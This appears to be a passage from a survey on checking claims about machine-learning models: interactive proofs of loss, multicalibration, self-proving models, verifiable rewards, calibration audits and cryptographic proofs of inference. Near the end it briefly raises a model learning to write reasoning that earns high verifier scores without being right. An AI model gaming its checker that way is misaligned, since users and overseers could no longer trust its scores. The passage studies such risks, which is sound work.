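Cryptographers call such protocols arguments rather than proofs, because a prover with unlimited computing power could cheat. That limitation seems acceptable when the prover is a company.

The same protocol applies to the buyer's original question. Suppose a seller claims to have minimized the loss over a benchmark class on a dataset of N examples. Herman and Rothblum show that a verifier can check this with about √N/ε² random draws from the dataset, if the training algorithm runs in polynomial time. The check doesn't establish that the dataset resembles the buyer's customers.

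### Later protocols by other researchers

Ngo and Kim address that last problem for algorithms that make a long series of statistical queries, each depending on the earlier answers, as when a training program repeatedly estimates which direction would reduce the loss. A learner needs about √*k* samples to answer *k* such queries, and then publishes the answers as a certificate. A user can work out all *k* queries in advance from these answers, then check the answers together on about log *k* samples from their own population. For 10,000 queries, ignoring constants, the learner needs 100 samples and the user about 9. If the certificate fails, the user knows not to rely on it, whatever population the learner used.

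Even one label can be expensive if, for example, a laboratory has to make and image two proteins to find out how they interact. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) has two competing provers, at least one of them honest, help a buyer decide which of two models is better. In the simplest protocol, the provers report the labels of a sample of records. If they disagree, the buyer checks one disputed label and after that believes the prover who had it right. When all records are equally likely and loss is the error rate, a more elaborate protocol finds a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times the better one's, still with one check. With a single prover, the buyer would need the labels of almost all possible records. However, the honest prover may need exponential time, and the paper shows that no general method can avoid this.

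*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) gives a simpler way to reduce the verifier's work when the claim concerns a single statistic, such as accuracy or the difference in error rates between two groups. To detect an error of size *g* in a claimed average, the verifier draws about 1/g² inputs but runs only about 1/g evaluations itself, and the model's owner does the rest. The owner must misreport at least a fraction *g* of the results to shift the average by *g*, so about 1/g random checks will probably catch a lie. For g = 0.01, the verifier does about 100 evaluations instead of 10,000. If the two sides use human judges who sometimes disagree, the method still works when *g* is more than twice their average disagreement.

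A verifier's messages can reveal its own data, which may be confidential. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) shows that protecting this data can remove the advantage of secret coin flips. Without privacy, a verifier that keeps its coin flips secret can check any label-invariant property with about √N samples, while the best known public-coin protocol needs about N^(2/3). Under a strict enough privacy requirement, any protocol with one question and one answer has a public-coin version that is about as efficient. The paper originally included private protocols based on commitments as well, but a November 2026 revision withdrew them because the verifier looked up its own samples in the prover's committed list, and each lookup revealed to the prover which record the verifier held.

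### One framework or two?

Verification and outcome indistinguishability (OI) both define trust relative to a checker with limited resources. Neither requires anyone to know Nature's probabilities, and both compare distributions through a limited set of tests.

But limiting the checker affects the two guarantees differently. Weaker tests make OI easier to satisfy, so it guarantees less. A weaker verifier uses less computation, and if the protocol is still sound, the guarantee is as strong as before, because the verifier accepts a false claim with only a small probability.

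In the half-and-half example, predicting 1/2 for everyone satisfies OI for all efficient tests, although each prediction is off by 1/2. No sound protocol would let a seller prove that these predictions are close to the true probabilities. If a secret key determines each person's outcome, a prover who has the key can expose the error by giving an observer the key, which lets the observer predict every outcome.

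The guarantees also cover different things. OI concerns averages over a population, and someone has to choose the tests. Soundness covers every strategy a dishonest prover might use. The 2025 arguments are somewhat closer to OI, since a false claim may have a convincing proof that no efficient prover can find. However, they weaken the guarantee by limiting the dishonest prover's computation, whereas OI limits the checker's.

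These differences make it hard to regard OI and interactive proofs as a single framework, but the two could still work together. A predictor either satisfies OI for a given class of tests or it doesn't, so a seller might be able to prove that it does to a buyer who has little data.

### Could a seller prove multicalibration?

It is easy to prove that a model is not multicalibrated. Hu and colleagues define multicalibration error as the largest error over all groups and ranges of predictions, so one bad group is enough to refute the claim. In the earlier lending example, a critic could name a group S. Suppose the model's predictions imply that 12 percent of all applicants are in S and repay, but the real figure is 8 percent. In a sample of 625 applicants, chance typically moves that figure by about one percentage point, so a gap of four points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

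The seller claims that no such group exists, and if the class is large, a list of groups that passed can't establish this. The seller can instead restate the claim as one about learning. Showing that no model in the class predicts the original outcomes better than a constant guess isn't enough. Suppose 5 percent of one group default and 15 percent of an equally large group do. Guessing "no default" for everyone is the most accurate rule for both groups, yet a predicted default risk of 10 percent for everyone is wrong for both. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) makes the general point that being indistinguishable from a constant probability is a stronger condition than being hard to guess.

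The right learning problem is to find a classifier that separates records with real outcomes from an equal number whose outcomes were simulated from the predictions. Bun and colleagues consider a class of tests in which reversing any test's answers gives another test in the class. They prove that if the largest advantage of any test in the class is *a*, the best classifier in the class has an error rate of exactly 1/2 − a/2. The test "in S and repaid" has an advantage of 0.04, so if we label the records it accepts as simulated and the others as real, we are wrong 48 percent of the time. Finding a group that breaks multicalibration is therefore a case of weak agnostic learning, which means finding a classifier slightly better than chance whenever the class contains one.

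In these terms, no test has an advantage above ε exactly when no classifier in the class has an error rate below 1/2 − ε/2. This is a lower bound on L(H), which is what certificates of loss establish. A buyer could run a verification protocol on the mixed records, get a classifier that is provably close to the best in the class, and estimate its error rate. If the rate is close to 1/2, no test in the class has a large advantage.

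Bun and colleagues use almost the same step to turn verification protocols into tests of whether two distributions match, and they call the relation between the two problems a mild equivalence. They mention multicalibration only as related work, so applying it here is an inference from their results.

The saving would depend on the groups. If each group consists of up to *k* income bands, the protocol for unions of intervals suggests that a buyer could check multiaccuracy with about √k/ε² examples, while searching for the worst group would take a number of examples proportional to *k*. Multicalibration is harder because the tests also use the predictions, so each group becomes a set of rectangles, with income on one axis and the prediction on the other. For disjoint rectangles, Bun and colleagues' best rate is about k^(6/7), times logarithmic factors and a large power of 1/ε. With richer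 groups there may be no saving, as in the class of random models.

The honest seller also has to find a nearly optimal classifier, which can be computationally infeasible. A seller who trained the predictor by repeated repairs has already faced this problem, because the repairs end only when a search for a bad group fails. But a failed search gives the buyer no short proof to check, and a dishonest seller could falsely claim that the search had failed.

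A competitor may be a better source of evidence. If a rival firm can find a bad group and would gain from naming it, the buyer can easily check that one group, as in the lending example. The idea of two competing provers comes from refereed learning, although Canetti and colleagues use them to compare models rather than to test calibration. If the rival names no group, the buyer would have to trust that it had searched for one.

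## How far the guarantees reach frontier models

A buyer who has confirmed that a model is right 95 percent of the time still doesn't know whether to believe a particular answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum proposed training a model to prove each answer as it gives it. They published the paper at the NeurIPS conference as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025).

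### Models that prove each answer

A Self-Proving model answers a question and then has to convince a fixed verifier. The verifier is a program that people write by hand for one task and prove to be sound, with soundness error *s*. The model's Verifiability, which is separate from the verifier's soundness, is the probability that the verifier accepts when the question comes from a stated distribution. A model is β-Self-Proving if this probability is at least β.

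High Verifiability implies accuracy. The verifier accepts at least a fraction β of the time, and it accepts wrong answers at most a fraction *s* of the time, so the model must be right at least β − *s* of the time. With β = 0.96 and *s* = 0.01, the model is right at least 95 percent of the time. An accurate model can still have low Verifiability, because it may give right answers that it can't prove.

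The experiment in the paper uses greatest common divisors. Suppose the model answers that the largest number dividing both 1071 and 462 is 21. Its proof is a pair of whole numbers, here −3 and 7, and the verifier checks that

−3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21

and that 21 divides both 1071 and 462. The division shows that 21 is a common divisor. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides 1071 and 462 also divides every sum of their multiples, and so divides 21.

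The verifier rejects a wrong answer no matter what proof comes with it, so the soundness error is zero. For example, 7 divides both 1071 and 462, but every sum of their multiples is a multiple of 21, so no pair of coefficients can produce 7. The pair −6 and 14 produces 42, but 42 doesn't divide 1071.

Amit and colleagues give two training methods. In Transcript Learning, the model learns to reproduce exchanges that the verifier accepted, so someone must already be able to produce proofs. The model is trained to match one proof, although the verifier would accept others, such as 19 and −44 in the example. They prove that the method reaches high Verifiability if some setting of the model's parameters does and the training objective is concave, roughly shaped like a single smooth hill. The second condition doesn't hold for neural networks in general.

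In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), the model writes its own proofs and training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. The method needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time. The authors leave the question of when it converges to future work.

They trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

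| Training | Right answers | Verifiability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript training, the model gave the right answer without a valid proof for more than a third of the pairs. The reinforcement run started from a model with Verifiability below 50 percent and took over a month on one GPU. Adding intermediate calculation steps to the transcripts worked much better, and those runs took about 75 minutes each. These models also proved answers for more pairs than can be solved in the number of steps the transcripts included.

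The authors acknowledge that each task currently needs its own model. They also warn about the shortcut of producing training data by picking a solution first and then constructing a problem to fit it. A model trained on such data may learn the patterns of the construction instead of how to solve problems.

The experiment was small, but the same verifier would give the same protection against a frontier model, because soundness doesn't depend on the prover. It is harder to say how many tasks have such a verifier.

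### Verifiable rewards

Amit and colleagues argue that developers already use their method, RLVF, widely, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) implements it with an added penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In RLVR, a program checks the model's output, and the model receives a reward if the output passes. Lambert and colleagues named RLVR in 2024, and it is now standard for large models.

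This is a fair description of the training step. Both methods sample an output, run a checker and reinforce what it accepts, and the proof that this raises the acceptance rate would work for any checker that accepts or rejects. But the user's guarantee depends on the checker. A common reward for mathematics questions compares the model's final answer with a stored one. A user with a new question has no stored answer, so they can't run this check.

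| Checker used for the reward | Can a user run it on a new question? | Can a wrong answer pass? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with a stored answer | No | No, if the stored answer is right |
| Tests of a computer program | Yes, if someone has written tests | Yes, if the tests miss the error |
| The divisor verifier | Yes | No |
| A checker for formal proofs | Yes, if the question has a formal statement | No, but the statement may not match the question |

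The success of RLVR is good evidence that large models can learn from a checker's feedback, which a month-long training run on divisors couldn't show. A model trained against stored answers may also be more accurate, but its user can still rely only on its average accuracy.

### Proofs that Lean has checked

The best example of a frontier system proving its answers comes from mathematics. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reported that the startup's system ran a non-public Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson noted in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a certificate in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Outsiders can't inspect the model,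 but the certificate means they don't need to. The same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as n^2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports that the exponent is formalized in Lean.

Amit and colleagues count earlier systems that write Lean proofs as Self-Proving models for one particular proof system. By that standard, the idea already works in frontier models for some of the hardest questions people have asked. But a list of successes isn't enough to determine a model's Verifiability, which also depends on the questions for which the model found no proof.

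People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out that a formal theorem may not match the informal claim it came from. Experts can take the time to examine the statement of a famous conjecture line by line, but for everyday questions, someone would have to write and examine a new statement each time.

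### Multicalibration in deployed systems

Multicalibration needs only data on outcomes, so it can cover tasks for which nobody can write a verifier. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe a version that Meta runs on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. They argue that companies had avoided multicalibration because someone had to list the groups, the algorithms were slow on large datasets, and the corrections could make predictions worse.

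MCGrad takes a list of features instead of a list of groups. It adds the model's prediction as a feature and trains decision trees to correct the remaining errors. A branch might pick out adults in a certain country with predictions between 0.2 and 0.3. Like the original repair algorithm, MCGrad then repeats the process on the new predictions. It stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls.

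In live comparisons, MCGrad beat Platt scaling, a standard method that applies a single curve to all predictions, for 24 of 27 models. On another Meta platform, it reduced overall calibration error for 86 percent of more than 120 models. These figures show that the method is useful, but they describe whole populations, so we can't tell from them how the worst-served group fared.

Some models may not need such a correction. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, with 10 to 20 groups per dataset. On tables of personal and financial data, the algorithms didn't improve worst-group calibration for simple neural networks, which were already well calibrated after ordinary training. Simpler corrections sometimes did nearly as well as the multicalibration algorithms. The algorithms helped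 more with large vision and language models, where there was more data. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the way the algorithms round predictions to a fixed set of values at every step.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, prove that adding groups can reduce squared error only if the groups contain information that the original predictor missed. They predicted whether answers from the language model Qwen3-8B were correct, starting with a predictor that was multicalibrated by topic. For computer-security answers with confidence between 70 and 80 percent, the average confidence of 76.1 percent was close to the accuracy of 74.7 percent. But accuracy was only 50.0 percent when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and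 90.6 percent for the remaining answers.

Adding groups based on the reasoning reduced squared error by 4.5 to 15 percent on four sets of questions. A user could then learn that answers like the one they received are right half the time. That warning is useful, but the user still wouldn't know whether their particular answer is right.

### Requests without a specification

Most requests to a frontier model have no formal specification. For example, nobody can define a correct summary of a contract precisely enough for a program to recognise one, so there is no verifier whose soundness could be proved.

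In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. The single-try score overstates how far a user can rely on the model for a given question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and there is no formal definition of what a photograph shows to check those answers against.

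Claims about safety are even further from what a verifier could check. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason gets weaker as models improve. None of the theorems in this line of work could have replaced METR's judgement, since nobody has a formal test for whether a model will cause a catastrophe.

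Outsiders may be unable to run even the existing tests. Calibration tests need the model's probabilities, which commercial providers increasingly hide, as Plaud (2026) noted in *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias*. The revised paper, *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026), shows how to work around this for true-or-false questions. Some services let users add a constant to the model's internal score for a chosen word. If an auditor subtracts 1.39 from the score for "true", the model answers "true" only when its hidden probability for "true" is at least 0.8.

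An auditor can estimate the calibration error with one such query per question, but needs much more data. For *N* questions, the bound on the estimate's mean squared error shrinks as N^(−2/5), compared with N^(−2/3) when the probabilities are visible. Ignoring constants, reducing the bound to 0.01 takes 100,000 questions instead of 1,000. In the terms of outcome indistinguishability, the auditor has less than sample access, and the provider can remove even this limited access by withdrawing the setting.

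### Proving which model answered

A user may also suspect that a provider has substituted a cheaper model. A cryptographic proof can rule this out, but it doesn't establish that the answer is right. If the advertised model makes a mistake, the provider can still prove that the model produced it.

These proofs have become much faster to produce, though proving still takes far longer than running the model. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) put the time for full proofs at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Proving is slow on ordinary processors even for a tiny model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 16 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. By November, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) could prove a run of 4,096 tokens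 through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core.

Solberg's proofs gradually reveal the model's weights, so they suit open models. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters. By default, each of its proofs covers only one token.

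Ordinary inference rounds decimals in ways that vary with the hardware, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The proof applies only if the provider serves that version. On a standard test text, the original and whole-number versions of Qwen2.5-32B gave the highest probability to the same next token 86.3 percent of the time. Das and colleagues propose a theoretical alternative that extends the 2008 protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum so that both parties can round and the prover shows that an output is close to the exact result.

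Anchuri and colleagues reduce proving time to milliseconds by checking only a sample. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the network's calculation, then reveals the values along a random path from the output back to the input. In their experiments, this distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version, whose weights are very similar. But one path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching a provider who alters a single value in a layer of 4,096. The method is much better at detecting a substituted model than a carefully altered answer.

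### Learned and human verifiers

Another line of research replaces the handwritten verifier with a trained neural network to cover more tasks. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, consider programming tasks whose requirements exist only in ordinary language and background knowledge. They train the verifier on examples with known answers, while one or more stronger models learn to interact with it. They expect this approach to scale better than hand-designed proof systems, and it can work wherever there are enough labelled examples.

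The resulting guarantee is weaker. Hammond and Adam-Day would ideally minimise the verifier's worst-case error, but training can only measure errors on the examples it has, and a prover may find a misleading argument unlike any of those examples. They also show that in an earlier version of this training game, the verifier and prover can settle into a stable pair of strategies that isn't a valid proof system.

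People can be verifiers too. Zhang and colleagues prove that a person can keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, however the model behaves, if each check has a known chance of catching a false claim and a known rate of human error. For example, a quick randomized check for the product of two large tables of numbers catches a wrong product at least half the time. Someone who makes no mistakes and accepts a product only if it passes five such checks will accept a wrong one with probability at most 1/32. But if they carry out each check correctly only 98 percent of the time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product falls to about 90 percent.

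Few everyday claims have checks this strong. Zhang and colleagues also consider a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has 50 requirements and breaks one, a random check finds the problem with probability 1/50. Finding it with 95 percent probability would take 149 such checks, so it would be quicker to read all 50 requirements. Interactive proofs can catch a single error because they use a polynomial encoding, which has no counterpart for an argument in ordinary prose.

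The evidence on how well this works in practice is mixed. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second language model played the human's part on difficult exam questions. The answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

A provider could also treat a learned verifier's score as a prediction and multicalibrate it, since Fedorova and colleagues' method can start from such a score. Users would then know how often answers with a given score had been right, for each topic and style of reasoning. That record could mislead them if the model learned to write reasoning that earns high scores. Fedorova and colleagues therefore never use the calibrated scores to train the model.
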